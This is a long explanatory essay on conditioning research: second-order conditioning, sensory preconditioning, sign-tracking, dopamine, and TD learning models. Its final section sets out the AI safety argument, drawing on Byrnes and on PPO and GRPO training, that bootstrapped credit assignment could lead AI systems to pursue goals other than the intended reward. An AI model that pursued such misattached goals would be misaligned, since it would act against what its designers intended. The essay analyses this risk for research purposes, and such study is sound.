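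The groups were small, and the rats had received the stimulation only a few times. A second experiment, with 28 rats, therefore used more stimulation and a test for which the two theories predicted opposite results. Rats respond less to a preconditioned cue after 48 pairings than after 12, possibly because they come to treat "the tone after the light" as a different event from "the tone alone", which leads to food. If dopamine strengthens the connection between cues, stimulation during 12 pairings should reduce responding, as too many pairings do. If dopamine adds value, the stimulation should increase responding.

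The stimulated rats lost the usual preference for the preconditioned cue, and again would not work for it. This is evidence against the idea that the stimulation added value to the cue, but it is weaker evidence that the stimulation strengthened a connection, because it might have disrupted learning instead. That is less likely given the first experiment, in which the same kind of stimulation helped the rats learn.

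Evidence from a different laboratory also suggests that dopamine matters when no cue has value. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, gave rats a drug that blocked either D1 or D2 receptors before pairing two neutral cues. They then paired the second cue with shock. Blocking either type of receptor weakened the fear that the first cue later produced. A single error in predicting value would be zero while the neutral cues were being paired, so dopamine must convey something else as well.

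### Where the brain makes the connection

The orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, seems to matter specifically for inferred value. In *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012) found that rats needed this area to respond to a preconditioned cue at the test, but not to a cue that had been followed directly by food.

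The orbitofrontal cortex helps to build the model as well as to calculate a value from it at the end. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, silenced the area in 21 rats during the first phase, when there was no value to calculate. The area worked normally from then on, and these rats learned about the food as well as 22 control rats did. At the test, the control rats responded more to the cue whose partner had been paired with food than to the other preconditioned cue, but the treated rats responded to both alike. The effect was modest, with p = 0.046 for the difference between the two cues in the control rats.

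*Preference by Association* (Wimmer and Shohamy, 2012) used brain imaging to study when people make the connection. In a scanner, 28 people saw pairs of pictures, then received money after some of the pictures, and finally chose between options that included pictures never followed by money. When the money arrived, the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, reactivated the earlier associations, and the value of the reward spread to the unrewarded pictures from the same pairs. This resembles replay, with the value worked out before the choice. *Temporal structure in associative retrieval*, which used a slightly modified version of the task, reports that people were unaware that the pictures had come in pairs, so this kind of learning does not need deliberate reasoning.

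*Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* found signs of the connection at the test. When people saw a preconditioned cue, their orbitofrontal cortex represented both its partner and the reward paired with that partner. The hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex were also more strongly connected on those trials. Todd and Holmes cite a review that found evidence for both routes and suggested that the details of the training may determine which one an animal takes. The route matters later because a value that spreads when the reward arrives can be stored, whereas one that the learner infers at the test need not be.

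### Taking away the reason for the value

Stored and inferred value are easiest to distinguish when the experimenter removes the source of the cue's value. After second-order training, the experimenter can do this in two ways, both without presenting the light. In extinction, the experimenter presents the tone without food until the animal stops responding to it. In devaluation, the tone keeps its link with the food, but the experimenter makes the food itself unwanted, usually by following a meal of it with a drug that causes nausea.

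After the first second-order trial in the earlier example, the light's value was 0.45 and the tone's was 0.5. If the experimenter now repeatedly plays the tone without the light or food, the tone's value falls to 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 and so on towards 0. The light's value stays at 0.45, because the light is absent whenever an error occurs. When the light next comes on, the critic will still predict 0.45, although that value came from a tone whose own value is now close to 0. A learner with a model would multiply 0.9 by the tone's new value and get a result close to 0.

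The learners described above give different patterns of results. In the table, the successor representation treats food as a separate situation.

| Learner | Light after sensory preconditioning | Second-order light after the tone is extinguished | Second-order light after the food is spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD | 0 | Stays at 0.45 | Stays at 0.45 |
| Successor representation | 0 | Stays at 0.45 | Falls to 0 |
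| Kalman TD | 0.83 per unit of the tone's value | Falls with the tone | Unchanged |
| Full model | 0.9 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |

Replay can produce any of these results, depending on which memories the learner replays and whether it does so before or after the change.

Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla ran the extinction test on rats in 1972. The University of Alberta's *Study 5* (1997), a guide for a student laboratory course, summarises their finding that extinguishing the first-order cue had no effect on the response to the second-order cue. In sensory preconditioning, by contrast, Rizley and Rescorla found that extinguishing the tone also removed the response to the cue paired with it. Holland and Rescorla reported in 1975 that second-order responses based on food survived both extinction of the first-order cue and devaluation of the food.

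Hart and colleagues ran the devaluation test on a preconditioned cue with 13 of their control rats. Some received the nausea drug straight after eating the sugar pellets and the others a day later, so only the first group learned to dislike the pellets. When the preconditioned cue came on again, the first group responded much less over the first two trials. Both groups stopped responding soon after because no food came. If mediated learning had given the cue a stored value, some of the response should have survived, but there was no sign of this.

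Cherkaoui's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Unconscious Associative Learning with Decoded Neuroreinforcement*, reports the same contrast in people. Extinguishing the first-order cue reduced responses to preconditioned cues but not to second-order cues, and second-order responses also persisted after devaluation. People were also more willing to work for second-order cues, as Sharpe's rats had been.

So the results for second-order cues mostly match plain TD, and those for preconditioned cues match inference from a model. The results for first-order cues match neither account fully. A TD critic would keep the tone's value at 1 after the experimenter had spoiled the food, but animals respond less to a first-order cue after devaluation. Yet they will still press a lever to produce one. A single cue can evidently have both stored and inferred value, and which one an experimenter sees depends on the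 behaviour measured.

Rescorla argued for another explanation of why second-order responses are durable, which is that the animal links the second-order cue to its own reaction. On a second-order trial, the tone excites or frightens the rat, and no food or shock follows. The rat may learn to become excited or frightened at the light without predicting what comes next. Such a link would also survive extinction and devaluation. But a habit of going to the food tray when a sound plays would not make a rat press a lever to hear the sound. If the cue instead triggers an emotion that the rat wants to feel again, this explanation is hard to distinguish from stored value.

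### When second-order value does fall

The main exception comes from pigeons. In *Second-order conditioning of the pigeon's keypeck* (Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk, 1977), birds learned that a white key light came before grain, and then that a blue light on the same key came before the white one. Two of the 18 birds barely pecked at the blue light. They also pecked much less at the white light over the sessions in which it followed the blue one, as if blue meant that no grain was coming. The other 16 pecked at the blue light about 80 per cent of the time.

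The experimenters then showed six of these birds the white light without grain. Five others received the white light and grain at unrelated times, and the last five continued to receive grain after the white light. When all the birds next saw the blue light, the first two groups pecked at it far less often than the third. The second group is more informative than the first because its birds still received grain in the chamber, so they had not simply stopped expecting food there.

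The two lights may have been similar enough for plain TD to predict the result. If a critic has a feature for "the key is lit" as well as one for each colour, extinction training with the white light also lowers the value of the shared feature, and therefore of the blue light. Rashotte and colleagues recognised this problem and developed a version with a tone as the first-order cue. They concluded from the whole series that the second cue's power depended on the continued power of the first.

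One result of the original experiment fits this conclusion less well. When the experimenters paired the white light with grain again, the birds fully resumed pecking at it, but their pecking at the blue light did not increase significantly. A bird that inferred the value of blue from the value of white should have resumed pecking at both. Rashotte and colleagues suggest that showing the blue light without grain in the first test had directly weakened the birds' response to it.

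*Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* (2021) reviews other studies with people, which have given mixed results. In one, people learned that a disease produced a substance in the blood, and then that a chemical caused the disease. Extinguishing the link between the disease and the substance did not change how strongly they thought the chemical caused the substance. In another, extinction did weaken the second-order response. In a third, which used a loud noise as the unpleasant outcome, the response weakened in people who had got used to the noise.

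The review reports a possible reason for these differences. Food and shock provoke strong reactions in animals, and a strong reaction may overshadow the less striking first-order cue that provokes it. The animal would then link the new cue to the reaction and learn little about what the new cue leads to. People in a laboratory react more mildly, so they may be more likely to learn the sequence of events and to revise their response when part of that sequence changes. If so, the strength of the emotion during training would help determine whether a second-order cue keeps its value. This explanation remains tentative because the experiments also differed in their cues and procedures.

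### When a means becomes an end

People can keep wanting something they first wanted as a means to an end, even after it stops serving that end. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy. One of his examples is a former sailor who came to love the sea because he earned his living from it. He is now a rich banker, but he still longs for the sea, perhaps more than ever.

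Stored value explains part of this. The sea gained value when it led to wages, and the TD rule does not make that value depend on still needing wages. Similarly, a rat can learn to press a lever for a cue that used to be useful only as a sign of food, even after it no longer wants the food.

But under TD learning, the sailor's longing would be more fragile than Allport believed. If he returned to sea and it led to nothing he valued, each voyage would produce a negative error. With a learning rate of 0.1, a stored value of 0.45 would fall below 0.05 after 21 such voyages. His longing can last if he stays ashore, where no unrewarded voyages would reduce it, or if the sea offers rewards of its own, such as company or excitement, which would give him a new reason to value it. The conditioning experiments show that a value can survive the loss of its original reason over the course of a test.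 They provide no evidence that it can survive a lifetime of unrewarded experience, or for Allport's stronger claim that a motive can sustain itself.

Fears can persist in the same way. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* notes that if second-order fear does not depend on the first-order cue, treating a patient's original fear may leave the derived one intact. A person bitten by a dog in a park might lose the fear of dogs and still avoid parks. On the TD account, visiting the park would help more than another meeting with a friendly dog.

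A cue can therefore keep its stored value after the reason for it is gone, until the learner meets the cue again and finds out. Inferred value changes as soon as the learner's model changes, and it can extend to cues the learner was never trained to value, like the number 14 bus. Mistakes in the model also affect inferred value. If the student has misheard which mill became a cinema, the wrong bus will look just as attractive as the right one would have.

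## Sign-tracking: pursuing the cue itself

The student who has just heard about the new cinema wants the bus only because it goes there, but animals often pursue the cue itself. In 1974 Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins described pigeons in a box about six feet long, with a small light at each end and a grain dispenser midway between them. Only one light signalled food. Soon after it came on, the dispenser offered grain for a few seconds, whatever the birds did. A pigeon would have eaten most by waiting at the dispenser, but the birds went to the light that signalled food, pecked it and hurried back, often too late to get much grain.

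Hearst and Jenkins used the term sign-tracking for approaching a cue that predicts a reward. Approaching the place where the reward arrives is called goal-tracking. Animals that do either have learned that the cue predicts food, but only sign-trackers behave as if the cue itself were worth reaching.

### Pecking a light, gnawing a lever

Paul Brown and Jenkins had come across the behaviour in 1968 while looking for an easier way to train pigeons to peck. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes the experiment. Seventy pigeons each saw a key light up 160 times, and grain followed every time without the bird having to do anything. All but two eventually pecked the key, most of them for the first time between the 20th and 40th trials. Chance reward cannot explain the first peck, though it might explain why a bird goes on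 pecking. Birds that received the light and the grain at separate times, or in the reverse order, did not reliably peck.

Rats do much the same with a metal lever that slides into their box before food arrives, licking and gnawing it. When the reward is electrical stimulation of the brain instead of food, they sniff and paw the lever, so the response to the cue depends on the reward it predicts.

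Sign-tracking can make it harder to earn the reward. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially, reported in 1961 that some of their animals began to fail at tricks they had already mastered. A raccoon they had taught to drop coins into a box for food began rubbing the coins together and would not let them go. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, list this among several cases in which an attraction to something associated with food interferes with getting it. In another case, chicks failed to learn to run away from food they could see, even though running away was the only way to get it.

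A second-order cue can attract an animal too. Mazur (2011), in *Spatial Pavlovian Conditioning*, describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla and Christopher Cunningham. Pigeons first learned that one key light preceded food. The experimenters then showed a new light for five seconds before the old one and gave no food. The pigeons came to peck the new light. They learned faster when both lights appeared on the same key, but they eventually pecked just as often when the lights were on opposite keys.

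Mazur showed pigeons two lights at once. One of them indicated where the next light, which preceded food, would appear. Neither helped much in predicting when that next light would come on. Only a minority of the birds pecked the informative light more at first, but none of the 16 pigeons tested ended up preferring the uninformative one.

### When pecking cancels the food

In a 1969 experiment by David and Harriet Williams, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, but if the pigeon pecked the key, the light went off and no grain came. All ten pigeons that began under this rule still started to peck, and nine of them continued. Other birds, which had first received grain for pecking, pecked slightly less when switched to this rule but were still pecking after more than 1,000 trials. Psychologists call this negative automaintenance. Salivation can be just as persistent. An earlier experimenter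 withheld food whenever his dogs salivated at the signal for it, and one dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials.

Pecking turned off the light, which until then had usually gone off just before grain arrived, so the pigeons may have found turning it off rewarding. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the light on after a peck. The pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials.

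The pigeons were still sensitive to the effects of their pecks. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon a red key, on which pecks cancelled the grain, and a white key, on which pecks made no difference. They matched how often grain followed the two colours, and found that the cancelling rule affected the birds' behaviour but did not eliminate the pecking. In another of the 1969 experiments, a second key lit up at the same time as the first, and pecks on it were harmless. The pigeons mostly pecked the harmless key and soon switched when the experimenters swapped the two, so they could learn where to peck much more easily than they could learn not to peck.

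*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) describes the reverse arrangement. One key colour signalled food and another signalled an electric shock, and a peck would prevent whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked on food trials, which lost them the food, and did not peck on shock trials, when a peck would have prevented the shock. Their pecking depended more on what the key colour predicted than on what the peck achieved.

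Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. When Federico Sanabria and colleagues later ran a similar procedure, their pigeons' pecking fell to about the level that remains after ordinary extinction. The key in their experiment stayed lit for a fixed time whatever the bird did, which may have affected the result. The effect also varies between birds, and one of Williams and Williams's pigeons collected more than 90 per cent of the available grain.

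### The lever or the food cup

Individual differences are easier to study in rats because experimenters have tested so many of them. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from 1,878 rats that had spent five days learning that a lever appeared for eight seconds before food. It scored each rat from −1 (went only to the food cup) to +1 (went only to the lever). The score averaged three comparisons between the lever and the cup: how often the rat touched each one, on what share of trials it did so, and how quickly it got there.

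| Type | Score | Rats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-trackers | 0.5 or above | 657 | 35% |
| Intermediate | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 650 | 35% |
| Goal-trackers | −0.5 or below | 571 | 30% |

By the fourth day, the scores had clustered towards the two ends of the range, though Meyer and colleagues admit that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Intermediate rats often visited both objects in a single trial.

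The two extreme groups learned at about the same speed, and another 51 rats that received the lever and the food at unrelated times learned neither response. Sign-trackers therefore don't seem to have misunderstood where the food comes from. Their preference was stable over 22 days of testing. It is partly heritable, but early hardship also makes sign-tracking more common, and the proportions vary between batches from the same supplier.

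Whether a rat approaches a cue also depends on the type of cue. Rats approach a light that precedes food, but they go to the food cup when the cue is a clicker. A rat that tracks a lever might therefore look like a goal-tracker in an experiment with sounds.

An animal can show that it wants a cue by approaching it, or by learning a new action whose only result is the cue, which is called conditioned reinforcement. Meyer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear. Rats with higher sign-tracking scores poked more, with a correlation of 0.62, and 0.64 in a second set of data. The score therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in how hard rats work for the lever, so the two measures overlap but are not the same. Rats will also work for cues that they do not normally approach, such as sounds. In experiments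 by Sharpe and colleagues on second-order conditioning, rats pressed a lever to hear a sound.

A third sign is that the cue renews the search for the reward. Meyer and colleagues report that after rats had stopped working for food, the cue restarted the behaviour more effectively in sign-trackers. Rats that tracked a food cue also went on to work harder for cocaine. *When cues take the wheel*, a 2026 review, applies the distinction to alcohol, gambling, binge-eating and internet gaming disorders, where a cue that is merely informative to some people may dominate the behaviour of others. *The effect of reward and punishment on the extinction of attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Ariza and González, 2025) suggests that a person's state also matters, and that chronic stress can make cues desirable in themselves.

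### What dopamine adds

If every rat learns the same prediction, something else must make the lever attractive to only some of them. In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues looked for this other factor in two lines of rats, one bred over 20 generations to move about a great deal in an unfamiliar place and the other to move very little. The active rats consistently became sign-trackers, and the inactive ones became goal-trackers.

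In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever during training, as a TD error should. In the goal-trackers, the food kept triggering dopamine release even after the rats had learned that the lever predicted it. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevented rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track.

*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, takes this as evidence for Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's incentive salience theory, which holds that dopamine makes a cue wanted and that this is separate from predicting what follows the cue. If dopamine signalled only the error in predicting reward, rats that predicted the food equally well should have had similar dopamine responses. The review adds that silencing dopamine neurons during the cue disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

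Sign-tracking does seem to depend more heavily on dopamine, but goal-tracking probably needs it too, so the two differ less sharply than the 2011 results suggested. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* still describes goal-tracking as independent of dopamine. But *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) reports that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response, and D2 receptors to learn only sign-tracking. That study used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking, so the kind of cue may account for some of the difference. In *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, Gillis and Morrison (2019) recorded neurons in the nucleus accumbens whose response to the cue matched the vigour of both behaviours.

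### A reflex that training cannot switch off

The plain TD rule estimates a cue's value but doesn't specify how an animal should respond to the cue. An actor trained by a critic should stop pecking in Williams and Williams's experiment, because pecking produces a negative error and not pecking produces a positive one.

In 2006 Peter Dayan and colleagues proposed that a built-in tendency to approach whatever predicts reward competes with what the animal has learned about its own actions. A simplified version shows why practice might not help. Let v be the light's value and w the weight of the approach tendency, with 1 − w left for the learned preference. Holding back earns one more unit of food than pecking, so the learned preference opposes the peck with a strength of 1 − w. The approach tendency favours it with a strength of w × v, and the pigeon pecks if

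w × v > 1 − w

If w is ⅔, the pigeon pecks whenever the light is worth more than 0.5. In the table, the light is initially worth 0 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Light's value before | What the pigeon does | Food | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Holds back | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Holds back | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Pecks | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.38 | Holds back | 1 | 0.69 |
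| 5 | 0.69 | Pecks | 0 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.34 | Holds back | 1 | 0.67 |

From then on the pigeon pecks on every second trial and loses half its food. Each time it doesn't peck, it gets food, which restores the light's value and makes it peck again. The pigeon already knows that pecking prevents the food from coming, so it has nothing more to learn. With w below 0.5, the light's value could never rise high enough to produce a peck.

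Lesaint and colleagues built a fuller model, first for rats and then for pigeons. One part plans ahead using a model of the task. The other stores a value for each feature, such as the light or the food tray, and favours actions directed at the features with the highest values. Most reinforcement learning programs attach value to a whole situation, or to an action taken in it, so they would credit the food to "holding back while the light is on". The feature system credits the light, which raises the light's value and makes a peck more likely. Lesaint and colleagues point out that if both parts had valued whole situations, both would eventually have settled on the best behaviour and the persistent pecking would have disappeared.

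With a weight of 0.9 on the feature system, the simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session. With a weight of 0.2, they soon stopped, like Sanabria's birds. These weights are not comparable with w in the table, because the simulated pigeons chose partly at random and could also explore or go to the tray. The pigeons with the 0.9 weight also moved their pecks to the harmless key, as the real pigeons had. That key's value was higher because food followed whether or not they pecked it.

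To explain why the food tray does not become even more attractive than the light, Lesaint and colleagues assume that the tray loses value between trials, because it is always there and usually empty. Another of the 1969 experiments, which included a harmless key that was always lit, gives some support for this. Pigeons pecked that key when it was the only one, but largely ignored it when there was also a key that lit up just before food arrived.

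The same assumption allows another interpretation of Flagel's dopamine recordings. A goal-tracking rat attends to the food cup. If the cup keeps losing value between trials, it never fully predicts the food, so the food keeps producing a prediction error. A sign-tracker attends to the lever, which is absent between trials and so keeps its value. Both dopamine patterns could then be prediction errors computed from different features, and explaining the recordings would not require a separate signal for wanting.

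The fit is qualitative, and Lesaint and colleagues set the weights by hand. They explain the conflict between the two pigeon laboratories by supposing that one had mostly sign-trackers and the other mostly goal-trackers, but nobody had classified the birds beforehand. A fair test would first measure how strongly each pigeon tracks an ordinary food signal, then see whether this predicts how much food it loses once pecking cancels food.

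### Choosing the better signal over more food

Pigeons will also give up food for a cue when no reflexive approach to the cue keeps them from the food. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall reported in 2010 that pigeons choosing between two options strongly preferred the one that gave less food. That option produced one colour on 20 per cent of choices, always followed by food, and a second colour on the other 80 per cent, never followed by food. The other option also produced one of two colours, but food followed each one half the time. In 100 choices a pigeon could expect 20 meals from the preferred option and 50 from the other.

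Plain TD learning predicts the opposite. Without discounting, the first option is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and the second is worth 0.5. The first option's best cue is a colour worth 1, while the second option's colours are each worth 0.5. A learner would prefer the first option only if it judged each option mainly by its best cue and gave too little weight to how rarely that cue appears. Zentall has argued for an explanation of this kind.

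Sharpe's rats lost very little by pursuing the sound, because no food was available, whereas Stagner and Zentall's pigeons could have chosen an option that gave more food every time. Unlike in Williams and Williams's experiment, the pigeons did not have to peck the valued cue to choose the worse option. The cue's attraction had spread to an earlier choice that only sometimes led to it.

### Is it a mistake?

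Outside the laboratory, signs of food usually come from the food itself, like the smell of cheese or the rustle of a mouse, so an animal that approaches the sign reaches the food. Mazur cites several experiments in which a cue was more effective when it appeared closer to the reward. Lesaint and colleagues suppose that the planning system and the feature system evolved to cooperate. The feature system would let a predator react to its prey's shadow before seeing the whole animal. In ordinary sign-tracking experiments, the two systems may favour different actions, but the animal usually loses no food.

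The pigeons' preference for informative colours may have a similar explanation. A wild bird that sees a bad sign loses little, because it can leave at once and search somewhere else. But Stagner and Zentall's birds had to wait for the trial to end.

Sign-tracking is therefore a sensible default, but it is hard to unlearn. Williams and Williams's birds had not given it up after more than a thousand trials. Lesaint and colleagues also cite an experiment in which many people had difficulty learning to earn a reward by doing nothing, so the problem is not confined to birds. Sign-tracking may also persist after the food loses its appeal. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports this result, though *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that another group has contested such findings.

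### Building the response into a machine

Two engineering papers from 2026 deliberately add this default to artificial agents. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) observe that a standard actor and critic cannot fully explain reflexive responses to cues, because everything the actor does depends on the results of its past actions. They add a separate Pavlovian component whose cues are features of the radio signals around the agent. In their simulations, agents guided by these cues adapted faster than agents that learned only from the results of their actions.

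*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Several simulated agents, which could stand for drones, search for a hidden target among obstacles and in areas without GPS. The Pavlovian component learns which radio cues go with good or bad outcomes at particular places. A further function turns each cue's value into a bias towards or away from that cue, which the agent adds to the scores of its possible actions before choosing one. Another component tracks the battery and the time remaining, and penalises wasteful behaviour more heavily as they run down. The agents learned faster than standard ones and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty.

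The push helps because places with good radio cues are better places to be. To test whether such an agent would sign-track even when doing so lost it reward, an experimenter could copy Williams and Williams and cancel the reward whenever the agent approached the cue. Judging from the simplified pigeon, the agent will keep approaching the cue if the push is strong enough and has a fixed weight, however well the rest of the agent has learned that approaching cancels the reward. A designer could avoid this by letting training reduce the weight of the push wherever it reduces reward.

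To behave like the stubborn pigeons, an agent must therefore store the cue's value separately from the actions it takes towards the cue, and the cue must have a location the agent can move to. The agent also needs a tendency to approach valued cues that learning cannot completely overrule. Ordinary actor-critic programs lack this tendency.

Actor-critic agents can still learn to work for a cue. Suppose a cue is worth 1 because reward usually follows it, and a button switches the cue on without any reward. The first press produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the actor becomes more likely to press again. The cue then ends with no reward, and its value falls. Pressing would soon stop if the cue appeared only after presses. If the agent also keeps meeting the cue in its usual place before a reward, the cue's value recovers, as it did with the reminder trials in second-order conditioning.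 The agent can then keep pressing until its critic has a feature that distinguishes a cue the agent switched on from one that precedes reward.

A learner starts to pursue a valued cue when it can act to reach or produce the cue, and when the cue's own value influences the choice to act more than the reward that follows. The pursuit lasts as long as rewarded encounters with the cue restore its value faster than unrewarded ones reduce it.

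## The argument that AI systems will acquire goals by this route

The simulated agents that followed radio cues did so because their designers had built in a push towards them. Several AI safety researchers expect capable systems to pursue unintended things without any such push, because training will attach value to the wrong features. Their argument has four premises:

1. The system learns value by bootstrapping, so value can pass from reward to a cue and from that cue to others.
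2. Value settles on whichever represented features win on order, salience and timing, whether or not the designer intended them to.
3. The system's choices follow its learned value and not the reward itself.
4. Training does not correct the error before it matters.

If all four premises hold, a designer could write a flawless reward function and still get a system that competently pursues a different goal. The premises are largely independent, and some hold much better than others for current AI systems.

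### Byrnes's theory of what gets the credit

Steven Byrnes gives the fullest version of the argument in a series of essays on brain-like AI. One of them, *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, treats credit assignment as a step at which such a system can acquire the wrong goals.

The basic component in his theory is a predictor, which uses everything the animal currently perceives and thinks to predict what some signal will be a fraction of a second later. The signal might be the release of digestive enzymes, a rise in a stress hormone, or a measure of how well things are going overall. The predictor of that last signal is called the critic.

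Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem train each predictor, but most of the time they receive no information about whether a plan will work, so they use the predictor's own output as the training target. If the animal's situation and thoughts stay the same, the prediction is its own target, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change. If the animal's thoughts change, the new prediction becomes the target for the old one, which is called bootstrapping. When food, pain or warmth arrives, the innate circuits override the prediction, and the resulting error changes the predictor.

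This lets a predictor that looks a third of a second ahead anticipate much later events, as long as some thought, like the idea of fetching the sweater, lasts until they arrive. Byrnes thinks the brain's critic predicts something closer to the next override than to the sum of all future rewards, which is what standard critics predict. As evidence, he says 40 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe doesn't afterwards seem twice as bad as 20 seconds.

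Byrnes also uses the theory to explain a story told by the therapist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then suddenly calm, and afterwards he enjoyed climbing ladders. In Byrnes's account, the innate circuits at first accepted the prediction of danger, and the predictor received an error to learn from only when they overrode it. Byrnes admits that this is speculative, and he worked out the circuit's behavior without simulating it.

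Under Byrnes's rule for credit assignment, the thought active at the moment gets the credit, subject to four qualifications. A thought is a combination of concepts from the learner's model of the world, so nobody can like football before they have a concept of football.

Built-in priors restrict which concepts a predictor can assign credit to. For example, a predictor of nausea may receive information about tastes but not sounds, which would explain why Garcia and Koelling's rats learned to associate nausea with tastes more readily than with sounds.

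The timing of credit assignment also matters. Suppose someone is walking and thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back. Their attention has to move to the punch before the brain assigns credit, or they will expect back pain whenever they think of the programme.

With food poisoning, the nausea starts hours after the taste is gone. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons representing tastes stay in a flagged state for several hours after they fire, and proposes that the flagged neurons get the credit, which would make the flag a long-lasting eligibility trace.

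He calls the last qualification "Finders Keepers" and thinks it is related to blocking. The first concept that predicts the signal well keeps the credit unless a better predictor displaces it.

A learner can assign credit to the wrong cause in several ways. A prizewinner may credit their lucky underwear. Someone Tessa has punched may become nervous around her identical twin, Jessa, if they confuse the two. The learner's model may also lack the right concept, as it does at the start of training, when it has no concepts.

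Understanding matters more under Byrnes's rule than it did in the conditioning experiments. Kamin's rats feared the noise although it did not cause the shock. A learner that works out who threw the punch will be thinking of that person when the credit arrives, so a better model of the world should lead to better credit assignment. But the learner has to understand the cause at that moment, and any other thought it has then can also receive some of the credit.

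### Language models with and without critics

Most language models are not built like the system Byrnes describes, which would learn by bootstrapping. A language model first learns to predict human text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a critic alongside the model. After each token (a word or part of a word), the critic estimates how much reward the answer will earn.

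Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a right answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, every token of the right answer then gets a credit of 0.75 and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.25. A mistaken step in the right answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

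Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well with GRPO. The objection to the first premise succeeds for models trained this way, because no part of the system learns the value of a cue. One cue therefore cannot pass value to another, as it does in second-order conditioning. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) mentions a finding that GRPO implicitly computes something like value. But the group average is a single number for the whole question, so it is the same at a promising moment halfway through an answer as at a hopeless one.

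Something like blocking could still occur without a critic. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, each one matches the average and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model has learned to solve a set of problems reliably using one feature, and its developers then add a second feature that predicts the right answers equally well. The model's answers are already all right, so the reward doesn't train it to use the second feature.

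Developers are also returning to critics as they train agents on longer tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for information. Its chance of answering correctly rises sharply after a successful search and falls after a failed one, but GRPO compares both outcomes with the same average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with a critic worked far better than comparing each reward with a running average. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that a critic helped assign credit along long sequences of tool use but added little when the model answered in a single turn.

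Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Critics helped most when each update used few attempts. On mathematical problems, GRPO caught up with the most lightly bootstrapped version of PPO at 256 attempts per update. For agents that worked at a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, it needed 2,048 attempts per update to catch up, although those comparisons rest on one training run each. So developers have the most reason to use a critic when attempts are long and take a lot of compute.

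Most of these new critics, however, do not learn by bootstrapping. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained theirs on the final reward. When they tried bootstrapped targets, the critic seemed to predict its targets almost perfectly, but the language model's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so they were easy to predict even when wrong. Wei and colleagues also trained their critics on final rewards, and *Le Critique* (2026) advises against relying on bootstrapping for either the critic or the model. Training on final rewards is Monte Carlo learning, so these critics should not show second-order conditioning.

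The model can still learn from a cue's value in the short run, because many developers let it bootstrap from the critic even when the critic itself does not bootstrap. In a setting that Qi and colleagues recommend, the error at the end of a long answer has a weight of only about 0.08 in the credit for the first token. Suppose the critic's estimate starts at 0.2, and a choice at the start of a 1,000-token answer leads, ten tokens later, to a cue that raises it to 0.8. The estimate stays there until the answer turns out to be wrong. The choice gets a credit of about

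0.98 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.08 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.52

Training therefore makes the model more likely to repeat a choice that led to failure, because the choice produced a promising cue. With full returns, the credit would have been 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The critic lowers its estimate for the cue after the failure, so the effect fades unless the cue keeps preceding reward in other answers.

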